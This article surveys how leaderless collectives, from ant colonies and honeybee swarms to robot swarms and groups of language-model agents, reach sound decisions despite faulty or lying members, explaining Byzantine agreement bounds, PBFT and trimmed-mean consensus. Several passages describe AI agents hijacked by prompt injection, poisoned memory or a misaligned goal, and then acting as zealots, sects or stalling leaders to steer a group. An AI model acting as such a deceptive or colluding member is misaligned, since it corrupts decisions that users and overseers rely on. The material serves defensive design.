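# Robustness of decentralized AI agent collectives to corrupted or deceptive members

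## Group decisions without a leader, and the ways a member can fail

A decentralized collective is a group of agents that makes decisions through exchanges among its members, without a leader. Ant colonies and honeybee swarms choose their homes this way. Engineers have copied the arrangement for swarms of small robots and, more recently, for groups of AI agents. Part of the appeal is that such a group has no single point of failure. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) notes that a swarm can keep working when individual robots break down.

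One drawback is that no leader can check the members, so when some are broken, misinformed or lying, the rest must rely on what they can learn from one another. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since about 1980 under the name Byzantine fault tolerance, which covers methods that let a network of computers reach agreement even if some of the machines behave arbitrarily. Biologists and roboticists came to the problem through the study of insects.

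### Two collectives at work

The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* lives in fragile places such as hollow acorns and rock crevices, and a colony has to move when its nest breaks up. Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2010) describe the process in *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering*. A minority of workers, the scouts, search for sites. A scout that finds a suitable site leads other scouts to it one at a time. Each follower inspects the site independently and may then start recruiting too. Scouts recruit more readily to better sites, so the population of a good site grows faster. When that population reaches a threshold, the quorum, the scouts stop leading and start carrying nestmates and brood to the site, which is much quicker. The switch is sharp, and *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes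 the chance of carrying as a strongly non-linear function of the number of ants already inside. The difference in recruitment rates lets the colony compare sites without any single ant having to do so.

A language-model agent is an AI agent that runs on a large language model, exchanges messages and can take actions such as searching the web or running code. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, had groups of seven agents answer mathematics and common-sense questions. Each agent first answers alone, then sends its answer to its neighbours, judges the answers it receives and revises its own. Its answer after a set number of rounds is final. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, used a simpler task, in which agents propose whole numbers between 0 and 50, argue for them in writing, and stop when two-thirds of the group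 votes to stop.

Many teams of language-model agents are centralized, with one agent handing out the work and assembling the results. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) expect a team with such a coordinator to keep its shared files more consistent. They expect a team without one to suffer less from a single slow member, but to have more messages and more conflicts. They also warn that the comparison with computer networks has limits, because agents talk in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, and an agent's failure may lie in the meaning of a well-formed message.

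### The best-of-n problem

Nest choice has the same form as many robot tasks, in which a group must together choose the best of $n$ options. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* (Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo, 2017) formalizes this as the best-of-n problem. Option $i$ has a quality $\rho_i$, scaled so that the maximum is 1. A group of $N$ members has decided once at least $(1-\delta)N$ of them favour the same option, where the designer picks a $\delta$ well below one half. With $\delta = 0$, everyone must favour it. More generally, a quorum is the number or share of supporters at which the group treats an option as chosen.

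Members can judge the quality of options only imperfectly. *Keep calm and vote on*, by Canciani, Talamali and colleagues, simulates robots whose estimates come from a normal distribution around the true value, with a quorum of 80% of the swarm. A group can still do better than its members if they broadcast good options more often. Zakir and colleagues explain that in many insect colonies and robot swarms, each member broadcasts its opinion at a rate proportional to the quality it perceives.

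How a member responds to a conflicting opinion also matters. Under the direct-switch rule, it adopts that opinion at once. Under cross-inhibition, which roboticists took from honeybees, it first becomes undecided, and others can recruit only undecided members.

The number game of Berdoz and colleagues tests only whether agents can agree. It is not a best-of-n problem, because no number is better than another. Lee and colleagues use questions with right answers, so their tests also show whether the group agrees on the right one.

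### What counts as deciding well

Suppose five language-model agents must choose between two patches for a piece of software. Patch A fixes the bug and patch B does not.

Agreement means that all uncorrupted members end with the same decision. Programming every agent to answer "B" whatever it sees would achieve this. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, use this kind of trivial solution to explain why theorists also require validity, which ties the decision to what the uncorrupted members proposed. (Theorists also require termination, meaning that every uncorrupted member eventually decides.) Validity comes in several strengths. Strong validity requires that if all uncorrupted members propose the same value, the group may decide only that value. Weak validity requires this only when the group has no corrupted members, so a single corrupted agent among the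 five removes this requirement.

Now suppose all five agents misread the test results, propose B and decide B. Their decision satisfies agreement and strong validity, but B is the wrong patch. Accuracy, which is how often the group picks the best option, is a separate property. Neither agreement nor validity refers to the quality of the options, so a theorem about them cannot guarantee accuracy without an added assumption about how well members judge.

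If three agents end at A and two at B, most of the group is right, but cohesion is poor because too few agents chose the same option. Ant colonies can split this way even when every ant chooses a good nest. When Stroeymeyt and colleagues offered colonies two equally good nests, all 33 colonies that knew neither nest split between them at first, and so did 29 of the 33 that already knew one.

Groups that decide faster usually do so less accurately or less cohesively. In *Speed-cohesion trade-offs in collective decision making in ants*, Franks, Richardson and colleagues (2013) held accuracy constant across 32 colonies and varied the urgency. Colonies were less cohesive when they decided faster. But better decisions don't always take longer. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, colonies chose more accurately when the nests differed in more respects,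 and took no longer to decide.

### How a member fails

Theorists rank failures by how much they allow the failing member to do. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (Mahe, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard ranking, in which a process may crash, omit messages, send them late, or be Byzantine and do anything. Each type of failure includes the one before it, since a crash amounts to omitting every message from some moment on, and an omitted message is one that is infinitely late.

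Most failures in insects, robots and language-model agents fall between lateness and completely arbitrary behaviour, so the classification needs more levels. A corrupted member is any member whose behaviour departs from the group's rules, whether by fault, hijacking or intent. A deceptive member is a corrupted member that sends false messages to steer the group.

The mildest failure is for a member to stop responding, which an AI agent may do because of a bug or because a tool it depends on never responds. *AgentCheck* (2026) is a workbench that injects faults into the output of agents' tools, including responses that arrive after the agent's time limit. Developers surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) also reported circular task dependencies, in which agents can wait on one another forever. A silent member does not support any option, but it still counts towards the size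 of the group. With a quorum of 80 in 100, 21 silent members are enough to block every decision.

A member may also make random errors. Insects do so constantly, and research on the best-of-n problem assumes such errors. In language models, they take the form of miscalculations or hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out in a large group. Lee and colleagues nonetheless class an erring agent as Byzantine even when it follows the protocol, because a neighbour reading its message cannot tell a mistake from sabotage.

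A misled member follows the rules in good faith but acts on false information. *AgentCheck* produces one by planting a fabricated fact in a tool's output, or by returning an outdated value with no error code. The false information can also have a delayed effect. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a doctored document that an agent picks up in a routine web search and stores in its long-term memory, where it affects unrelated work weeks later. In the theory, a misled member counts as uncorrupted because it has broken no rule, so validity protects its false proposal as it does those of other uncorrupted members.

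A zealot always promotes one option and ignores what others say. The term comes from the physics of opinion, and *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) defines zealots as voters that never change opinion. An attacker can turn an AI agent into a zealot by prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool description. Training could have the same effect without an attacker if it gave the agent a misaligned goal that only option B satisfies.

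A contrarian has no preferred option and always backs whatever the majority opposes. Galam introduced this type in *Contrarian Deterministic Effect* to explain elections that end almost level. If people discuss in pairs, a share $x$ of the population is contrarian and a share $p$ supports an option, *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025) gives the support after one round as $(1-2x)p + x$. With 10% contrarians, support of 90% falls to 82% after one round, and the distance from an even split shrinks by a fifth each round. An AI agent could become a contrarian by accident if its designer told it to play devil's advocate without saying when to stop.

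A Byzantine member is one that the designer assumes could do anything, whatever its motive, including lying, colluding and telling different members different things. A designer who plans for the worst does not have to guess what an attacker, or a capable agent hiding a misaligned goal, will try. The designer can then establish a fault bound, the largest number or share of corrupted members under which a stated guarantee still holds. For the classical agreement problem, this bound is just below one-third, which *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) writes as $N \geq 3B+1$ for $B$ misbehaving members among $N$. Experimenters often use the word "Byzantine" more loosely. The Byzantine agents of Berdoz and colleagues must send the same message to everybody and cannot forge identities, so they are much less able to deceive than the members the theorems allow for.

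The Byzantine assumption already includes collusion. Collusion matters a great deal for zealots, who may cancel one another out if each pushes a different option. Canciani and colleagues call a group of zealots that all push the same option a sect. AI agents can form a sect without coordinating, because injected instructions can cascade from one agent to the next, as developers surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* reported. The number of corrupted members can therefore grow while the group is deciding.

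Shared error can look just like collusion. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026), on networks of clinical AI agents, argues that agents with similar architectures may hallucinate in similar ways, which undermines the assumption that faults are independent. Ten agents with the same blind spot affect a vote as much as ten conspirators, although none of them is lying. A system that tolerates 33 faulty agents in 100 can still fail if one flaw affects 60 at once.

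### Three kinds of damage

Canciani and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that corrupted members can cause. In a denial of service, the group stays split and never decides. In a slowdown, it decides late. In what they call wrong addressing, it chooses an inferior option. They built an attacker for each outcome. Robots that change their opinion at every step cause deadlock, contrarians cause delay, and a sect causes the wrong choice. The first two outcomes overlap, since a slowdown that goes on long enough is a denial of service.

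Which of these is worst depends on the task. A colony whose nest has just broken up is exposed while the scouts deliberate, so choosing a mediocre home quickly may be better than finding an excellent one later. Agents voting on whether to release a large payment can usually do nothing without much harm, but a wrong yes may be impossible to reverse.

### A hundred members, ten of them corrupted

Very different kinds of evidence can be compared using one example, in which a hundred members must choose between option A, worth 1, and option B, worth 0.8. Ten corrupted members push B. The other ninety follow the rules and judge the options with some error, and the quorum is 80. These numbers fall within the range that Canciani and colleagues simulated, using swarms of 100 robots, up to 20% of them malicious. The group loses a fifth of the available value if it chooses B, and may lose all of it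 if it makes no choice.

Ten corrupted members in a hundred can affect the outcome, even though they are far below one-third of the group. Because the ten support B, A needs 80 of the 90 uncorrupted members to reach the quorum, while B needs only 70. The ten may also send more than their share of messages. Suppose the ninety are evenly divided and send messages in proportion to the quality of the option they support, so that A's 45 supporters send 45 messages in the time that B's 45 honest supporters send 36. If the ten are zealots who send messages at the full rate, as the attackers in those simulations do, they add 10 messages and B leads by 46 to 45. If they were limited to the honest rate for B, they would add 8, and A would lead by 45 to 44.

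Validity does not guarantee that the group chooses A either. Strong validity rules out B only when all ninety uncorrupted members propose A. If each of them judges correctly nine times in ten, independently of the others, all ninety will be right in fewer than one decision in ten thousand. In the remaining decisions, a protocol could satisfy strong validity and still choose B.

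## Theorems on agreement among members that may lie

The theory of agreement among lying members grew out of work on SIFT, a fault-tolerant flight-control computer that SRI International, a research institute in California, was developing in the late 1970s. Its designers assumed that majority votes among the processors would settle any disagreement over clock times or sensor readings. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) showed that majority votes are not enough, because a faulty processor can send different values to different processors.

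Suppose three processors synchronize their clocks by each setting its own to the middle of the three readings. A reads 10, B reads 20, and C is faulty, reporting 0 to A and 30 to B. A takes the middle of 0, 10 and 20 and sets its clock to 10. B takes the middle of 10, 20 and 30 and sets its clock to 20. Both followed the rule, but their clocks are still 10 apart. Before "Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults" (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, according to Lamport's later note on the paper.

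### Three members and one liar

The problem got its usual name from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Divisions of a Byzantine army surround a city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan, although some of them are traitors. (The generals were Albanian at first, but Lamport's own note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* credits a colleague, Jack Goldberg, with realizing that there were Albanians outside Albania.)

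Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a single message. A commanding general sends an order to the lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

The role of commander lasts for only one message. In a group without a leader, each member takes a turn as commander to announce its own proposal. Afterward, all uncorrupted members hold the same list of proposals, and if they apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote, they reach the same decision. Pease and colleagues call this agreement on the list interactive consistency.

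With one commander, two lieutenants and one traitor among the three, no procedure meets both conditions. The proof compares three situations:

1. A loyal commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal.
2. A loyal commander orders a retreat. Lieutenant 1 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 2 that the order was to attack. Lieutenant 2 must retreat.
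3. The commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Each lieutenant truthfully tells the other what he heard.

Suppose a traitorous commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and each lieutenant reports his order to the other. Lieutenant 1 would have the same messages if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 2 were lying, so he must obey the order to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things. Further questions do not help, because the traitor can keep answering as a loyal general would in the situation he is imitating.

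Lamport and colleagues advise the reader to be very suspicious of this argument, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues give the rigorous version in the 1980 paper. They construct three complete histories of messages, including reports of reports of reports, and show by induction that the honest members cannot tell them apart even after infinitely many rounds.

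### From three members to a hundred

Suppose a procedure let six members tolerate two liars. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six parts. One traitor would control only two parts, which the procedure tolerates, so three generals could cope with a traitor. Since they cannot, no such procedure exists. The same argument, with each general playing at most $f$ parts, shows that no group of $n \leq 3f$ members can tolerate $f$ liars.

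A group with $f$ liars therefore needs $n \geq 3f + 1$ members to guarantee agreement. That means at least 7 members for two liars, 31 for ten, and 100 for 33. A group of 100 with 34 liars no longer has the guarantee.

Agreement is possible above the bound. With four generals and one traitor, two rounds of messages are enough. The commander sends an order to the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each lieutenant then has three reports of the order and follows the majority, or retreats by default if all three differ. If the commander is loyal, at most one report is false, so the majority is right. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they hold the same three reports and make the same decision, even if the commander sent them different orders.

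Seven generals with two traitors need a third round, because a lieutenant may now lie to support a lying commander. The lieutenants treat each report as a new order and run the two-round procedure on it, so messages take the form "Lieutenant 3 told me that Lieutenant 5 told him to attack". For a single order among seven generals, the last round takes $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ messages. Among a hundred generals with 33 traitors, it takes $99 \times 98 \times \dots \times 66$, or about $10^{65}$. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) gives a procedure for $n$ generals with $f$ traitors that needs $4f + 4$ rounds, but its message count grows no faster than $n^5$.

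### Signatures and the number of rounds

The proof for three generals works because Lieutenant 1 cannot check what the commander told Lieutenant 2. Unforgeable signatures let him check. A lying lieutenant can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander, and a commander who signs both "attack" and "retreat" is exposed when the lieutenants compare messages. In the signed procedure of Lamport and colleagues, each lieutenant adds his signature to any order he has not seen before and passes it on to those who have not signed it. All loyal lieutenants end up with the same set of signed orders and apply the same rule to it. The procedure works for any number of traitors.

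With digital signatures, the honest members share one list of proposals however many members lie, but the list includes the liars' proposals. For a majority vote to reflect the honest members' unanimous choice, they must outnumber the liars, so a group with $f$ liars needs $n \geq 2f + 1$ members. Lamport's note gives this figure for groups with digital signatures. A signature also shows only who sent a message. An AI agent controlled by an injected prompt still has its key and will sign whatever the prompt tells it to.

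Signing messages does not reduce the number of rounds needed for agreement. For example, a group of four generals might have two traitors, the commander and Lieutenant 1. In the first round, the commander sends a signed order to attack to Lieutenants 2 and 3, and a signed order to retreat to Lieutenant 1. In the second round, Lieutenant 1 shows the retreat order only to Lieutenant 2. If the procedure ends there, Lieutenant 2 has seen both orders and Lieutenant 3 has seen only one, so they may disagree. A third round lets Lieutenant 2 pass the retreat order to Lieutenant 3. The traitors cannot use that round to show a new order to only one lieutenant, because an order arriving then must carry three signatures. At least one of those belongs to a loyal general, who also sent the order to everyone else.

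Dolev and Strong proved that no procedure can guarantee agreement in fewer than $f + 1$ rounds, even if the faulty members only fail to pass messages on. Their proof starts from a history in which everyone must decide one way and changes it in small steps into one in which everyone must decide the other way. If a procedure used only $f$ rounds, then at each step some correct member would see no difference, so the decision could never change, which is a contradiction.

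For the hundred members with ten liars, the minimum is eleven rounds. Members can usually do better by making random choices. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains that randomization reduces the expected number of rounds to a constant. Long runs are still possible, but their probability falls exponentially with their length.

### When messages can take any length of time

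These procedures all assume that a member can tell when a message is missing. Lamport and colleagues use a time limit for this, which requires a known maximum delay and roughly synchronized clocks. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that without a time limit, every deterministic procedure for choosing between 0 and 1 has at least one possible run in which nobody ever decides. This holds even if nobody lies, every message eventually arrives, and at most one member may stop without warning. The members have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot tell a stopped member from a slow one.

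A situation is open if the group could still end at either 0 or 1, depending on the order in which messages arrive. The first half of the proof shows that some starting situation is open. If none were, we could take a start that leads to 0 and change the members' inputs one at a time until it led to 1. At some point, changing the input of a single member, M, would flip the outcome. But M might stop before sending anything. The others would then see no difference between the starts before and after that change and would have to decide the same way in both, so one of the two starts must be open.

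The other half of the proof shows that when both outcomes are still possible, they can remain so. Whichever message is due next, some order of deliveries ends with that message and leaves both outcomes possible. Otherwise the decision would depend on a single step by one member. That member could stop at that point, and the others would have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step. Some schedules therefore deliver every message and still never produce a decision.

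The theorem rules out a guarantee that the group will finish. It does not imply that endless runs are likely or that members will reach conflicting decisions. Fischer and colleagues pointed to two ways around the result, either making more realistic assumptions about timing or requiring only that the group finish with probability 1. *Randomized Byzantine Generals* (Rabin, 1983) took the second approach, with a procedure that tolerates liars, works without a time limit and takes a small expected number of rounds, whatever the size of the group. Language-model agents face the problem in practice because, when one goes quiet, the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is waiting for a slow tool.

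### One decision of Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) makes assumptions about timing only where they are unavoidable. Late messages can delay its protocol but cannot cause disagreement. The protocol is for services that run as identical copies on several machines, all of which must carry out the same requests in the same order. One machine acts as leader and proposes the order, which takes effect only after enough of the others confirm it.

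Suppose 100 agents, up to 33 of them corrupted, maintain a piece of software this way. One decision goes as follows:

1. A user sends the leader a signed request to install patch A.
2. The leader gives the request the next free number, say 58, and proposes it to all the others.
3. Each of the others checks the signatures, and checks that it has not accepted a different request as number 58 from this leader. If all is well, it tells everyone that it accepts.
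4. An agent that has the proposal and $2f = 66$ matching acceptances knows that 67 agents stand behind it. It then sends everyone a commit message.
5. An agent that has 67 matching commit messages, which may include its own, installs the patch once it has carried out all the requests with lower numbers. It then reports the result to the user.
6. The user trusts the result when $f + 1 = 34$ reports match, since at least one of them comes from an honest agent.

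The group can't wait for more than 67 replies, because 33 of the 100 agents may never answer. Any two sets of 67 agents have at least 34 in common, and at least one of those must be honest. An honest agent never accepts two different requests as number 58 from the same leader, so two requests can't both collect 67 acceptances. The commit messages preserve the decision if the leader changes, because a new leader must first gather reports from 67 agents, and at least one honest agent among them will remember request 58.

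A corrupted leader cannot make honest agents install different patches under the same number, but it can stall them by sending nothing, or by proposing A to some agents and B to others so that neither gets enough acceptances. The other agents can detect the stall only by waiting. A user who gets no answer sends the request to every agent, and each starts a timer. When the timers run out, the agents call for a new leader, and the next one in a fixed order takes over. The wait doubles each time a new leader fails, so it eventually exceeds the real network delay.

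At most $f$ corrupted leaders can come up in a row, but the total delay can still be long because the wait doubles with each replacement. Suppose the ten liars of the running case are the current leader and the next nine in line, and the agents allow the first replacement ten seconds. The waits for the nine corrupted replacements total $10 + 20 + 40 + \dots + 2560$ seconds, or about 85 minutes. A corrupted leader could also keep its position and slow down every decision by making each proposal just before the timers ran out.

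Castro and Liskov used the protocol to replicate a file server, which ran only 3% slower than an ordinary, unreplicated one. However, the version they measured could not yet change leaders, so this figure applies only when the leader works correctly.

The protocol also relies on two assumptions that are doubtful for language-model agents. The first is that the copies fail independently. Castro and Liskov suggest ensuring this by giving the copies different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators, but agents that run on the same model share its flaws. The second is that every copy gives the same result for the same request, but a language model that generates text partly at random may answer the same question differently each time. Such agents can use the protocol to agree on a text that one of them has written, but they can't each write their own and expect the results to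 match.

### Members that hear only some of the others

The results so far assume that every member can send messages to every other. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) examines networks with missing links. In one example, four members form a ring in which x and y can reach each other only through u and w. Four members can tolerate one liar when all are directly linked, but this group cannot reach agreement. A corrupted u can filter the messages passing through it so that x and y always get different accounts. This remains true even if x and y know that the liar is either u or w.

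Agreement depends on the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would disconnect it. Dolev proved that agreement among members that include $f$ liars is possible if and only if $f$ is less than a third of the membership and less than half the connectivity. The connectivity must therefore be at least $2f + 1$, which means that any two members have $2f + 1$ routes between them that share no intermediate member. The liars can be on at most $f$ of these routes, so at least $f + 1$ true copies of a message arrive and outnumber the false ones. With ten liars, each pair of members needs 21 such routes.

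The condition is the same whether or not the members know the layout of the network. Tseng and Vaidya (2012) point out in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that this level of connectivity is not necessary if links carry messages in only one direction. Signatures relax the condition much further, and Lamport and colleagues then require only that the loyal generals can reach one another without going through a traitor.

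### Averaging without the extremes

Sometimes a group only needs its members to end up close to the same number, such as an estimate of how good a site is. The one-third bound still applies. Lamport and colleagues considered three generals, one of them a traitor, who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. If the loyal generals could do this, they could also agree exactly on an order, by letting 1:00 stand for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". Exact agreement is impossible for three generals with one traitor, so approximate agreement is too.

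Approximate agreement does allow much simpler procedures. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, designed one for members that know nothing about the network beyond their own neighbours. Its name is W-MSR, for Weighted Mean Subsequence Reduced. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) sets out the rule that each member follows in every round:

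- Collect the neighbours' current values.
- Of the values above your own, discard the $f$ highest, or all of them if there are no more than $f$.
- Of the values below your own, discard the $f$ lowest, or all of them if there are no more than $f$.
- Take a weighted average of your own value and those that remain, and make it your new value.

In one example, six members all hear one another. Five are honest and hold the values 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. The sixth is a liar, so $f = 1$. It sends 0 to the member at 0.80 and 3 to the member at 0.70.

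The member at 0.80 discards the liar's 0 and the honest 1.00. It averages 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90, with equal weights, and moves to about 0.79. The member at 0.70 discards only the liar's 3, because it hears nothing below its own value. It averages the five honest values and moves to 0.83. The gap between the two shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.04. If they had averaged everything they heard, they would have ended at 0.69 and 1.19, further apart than before.

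A member keeps a liar's value only if it lies within the current range of honest members' values. If the liar's value is above the member's own, the member keeps it only after discarding $f$ other values at least as high. At most $f$ of these $f + 1$ values come from liars, so at least one honest neighbour holds a value at least as high as the liar's. The same reasoning applies to values below the member's own. Honest values therefore never leave the range in which the honest members started.

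Liars can still shift the result within that range. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that no resilient procedure can guarantee the true average of the honest values. In the example, the member at 0.80 discarded an honest value of 1.00, which it had no way of recognizing as honest.

The rule also requires more of the network than exact agreement does. A network could have two camps of fifty members each, with every member hearing the other 49 in its own camp and exactly one member of the other camp. The connectivity of this network is 50, far more than the 3 that Dolev's condition requires for one liar. If one camp starts at 0 and the other at 1, with $f = 1$ and no actual liars, each member discards the one value that differs from its own and averages the rest, which are all the same, so neither camp ever changes its value.

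LeBlanc and colleagues introduced r-robustness to exclude such networks. In the form that Lee and colleagues use for their language-model agents, a network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of members that don't overlap, at least one group contains a member with at least $r$ neighbours outside its own group. The network of two camps is only 1-robust. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), W-MSR brings all honest members to the same value if the network is $(2f+1)$-robust and no honest member has more than $f$ liars among its neighbours. This limit applies to each neighbourhood, so a large network may contain many more than $f$ liars. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that $2f$-robustness is not enough, because for every $f$ there is a $2f$-robust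 network on which W-MSR fails.

If a hundred members all hear one another, their network is 50-robust, because the smaller of any two groups with no members in common has at most fifty members, each with at least fifty neighbours outside the group. The theorem then covers up to 24 liars, compared with 33 for exact agreement.

The designer has to estimate $f$ in advance, and if the estimate is too high, members throw away good information. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* notes that working out how robust a large network is takes a prohibitive amount of computation. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) reports that checking the proof by computer revealed misplaced quantifiers in the main theorem and missing steps in the argument, the kind of reasoning errors Lamport and colleagues had warned about in this field.

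### Agreement on the wrong option

In the running case, a hundred members choose between A, worth 1, and B, worth 0.8, and ten liars push B. Ten is well within the bound of 33, so if all the members can reach one another within a time limit, the ninety honest ones are certain to reach the same decision. Suppose 48 of the honest members propose A and 42 propose B. The procedure works correctly and gives them all the same list of a hundred proposals. B leads on that list by 52 to 48, so a majority vote picks B.

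Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but did not try to define "bad". They argued that traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". This makes the generals' opinions the only standard for a good decision. But in a best-of-n problem, the quality of the options does not depend on the members' opinions, and an even split may just mean that the better option is hard to recognize.

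The liars do more damage when the honest members judge less accurately. A, the correct option, wins if at least 51 of the 90 honest members propose it. If each of them is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, A wins almost every vote. If each is right only 60% of the time, A wins just over 75% of votes, compared with more than 95% if the liars were absent.

Validity conditions differ in how much they limit the damage from liars. Weak validity imposes no limit when the group contains liars, and would even allow an option that nobody proposed. Strong validity helps only in the rare case that all ninety honest members agree. *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a University of Rochester slide deck, uses another common version, which requires the decision to be an option that some honest member proposed. With two options, this is equivalent to strong validity, and it allows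 B as soon as one honest member mistakenly proposes it. With more options, it is stricter than strong validity because it excludes options that only liars proposed.

*IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a form of validity for AI agents but requires less agreement. In tasks such as group hunting, it requires only that at least $k$ agents act together or that none does. This reduces the number of agents the group needs but does not help the agents pick the right target.

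Median validity comes closer to accuracy. It applies to proposals that can be ordered, such as numbers, and requires the decision to be within a fixed number of positions of the median of the honest proposals. Lamport and colleagues mention using the median to keep a result within a reasonable range, and Castro and Liskov suggest it for values that may differ slightly between honest machines, such as clock readings.

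To use it in the running case, members would report how good they think each option is instead of voting. The group would agree on the list of estimates, take the median for each option and choose the option with the higher median. Suppose the ten liars all report the lowest possible value for A. With the ninety honest estimates ranked from lowest to highest, their median lies between the 45th and 46th, and the liars move the group's median down to between the 40th and 41st. If the honest estimates are normally distributed around the true value, the median shifts by about a seventh of a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.2, A's median would typically be about 0.972 instead of 1. If the liars also exaggerate B, its median would typically be about 0.828 instead of 0.8, and A would still win.

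This works only because the honest estimates centre on the truth. If sixty of the ninety have read the same doctored report, the median will reflect that report. Median validity does not protect against this, because misled members still count as honest.

The theorems on exact agreement also treat the honest members' proposals as fixed. Each member announces its proposal once, so in a group of 100, ten liars can add ten false proposals to the list but cannot change the other ninety. Ants, robots and language-model agents, however, influence one another while they are still deciding, so a false message may turn an honest supporter of option A into an honest supporter of option B. Simple rules that rely on this influence may tolerate far fewer faulty members. For the approximate-majority protocol, in which members copy one another in random encounters, the limit is only about the square root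 of the group's size.

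## Experiments on how colonies decide well with fallible members

Influence between members can correct mistakes as well as spread them. Ant colonies and honeybee swarms depend on this influence because their members judge imprecisely. In *Variability in individual assessment behaviour and its implications for collective decision-making*, O'Shea-Wheller, Masuda and colleagues (2017) let isolated rock ants explore nests of differing quality. The workers stayed longer in better nests, so they could tell good from bad, but different workers spent very different lengths of time in the same nest. Colonies of such workers usually choose well, and experiments since about 2000 have shown which parts of the decision process correct which errors.

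### How a honeybee swarm chooses

When a honeybee colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with about half the workers, and this swarm of several thousand bees settles in a cluster, usually on a tree branch. *Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003) describes how the swarm then chooses a new home. Several hundred scouts fly out to search for hollow trees and other cavities. The dozen or so that find a suitable one return and perform waggle dances on the surface of the cluster, which tell other scouts where the site is. Those scouts inspect the site and may dance for it too. Gradually one site comes to dominate. Scouts then begin "piping", a vibration that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles, and an hour or so later the swarm takes off.

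Scouts dance longer for better sites, according to Live Science's *Head Butts & Waggle Dances*, so better sites attract more recruits. Scouts eventually stop dancing even for good sites, and soon after that they stop visiting them. A site therefore keeps its support only if new scouts keep approving it.

A simplified version of the running case shows how these rules correct a mistake. One scout finds A, worth 1, and another finds B, worth 0.8. Each dancer attracts recruits in proportion to the quality she perceives and then retires. If nobody errs, the ratio of A's dancers to B's grows by a factor of 1.25 with each round of recruits and reaches about three to one after five rounds.

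Now suppose the first scout at B dances as if the site were worth 1.6, twice its true value. In the first round, B gets 1.6 times as many recruits as A. But B's recruits inspect the site themselves and dance for it at 0.8, so A almost catches up in the third round and leads from the fourth. If the recruits had copied the strength of the first scout's dance instead of inspecting the site, B's lead would have grown every round. Seeley and Visscher expect followers to correct an erring scout in this way, although they did not test it.

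Cronin (2013), in *Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants*, tested how ants of a trail-following species weigh recruitment against their own inspection of nests. An existing scent trail strongly influenced the choice between two equally good nests. It had less influence when it led to a type of nest the ants slightly disliked and none when they strongly disliked it, so a misleading trail had the most effect when a wrong choice would do the least harm.

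### Stop signals between rival scouts

Groups of honeybee scouts choosing a nest compete to attract enough bees, and they also hold one another back. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) found in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* that nest scouts use the stop signal, in which a bee butts its head against a dancing bee and gives a short buzz. Biologists already knew that a forager attacked at a food source will return to the hive and give this signal to bees dancing for that source. Seeley told Live Science that he and his colleagues had thought of nest choice as "just a race" between the groups.

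They first filmed 40 dancing scouts, 20 on each of two swarms. Twenty-three of the scouts received a total of 109 stop signals from 40 different bees, and stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the signals began. One signal usually has no immediate effect, and signals have to accumulate before a dancer is likely to stop, so a single mistaken signal does little harm.

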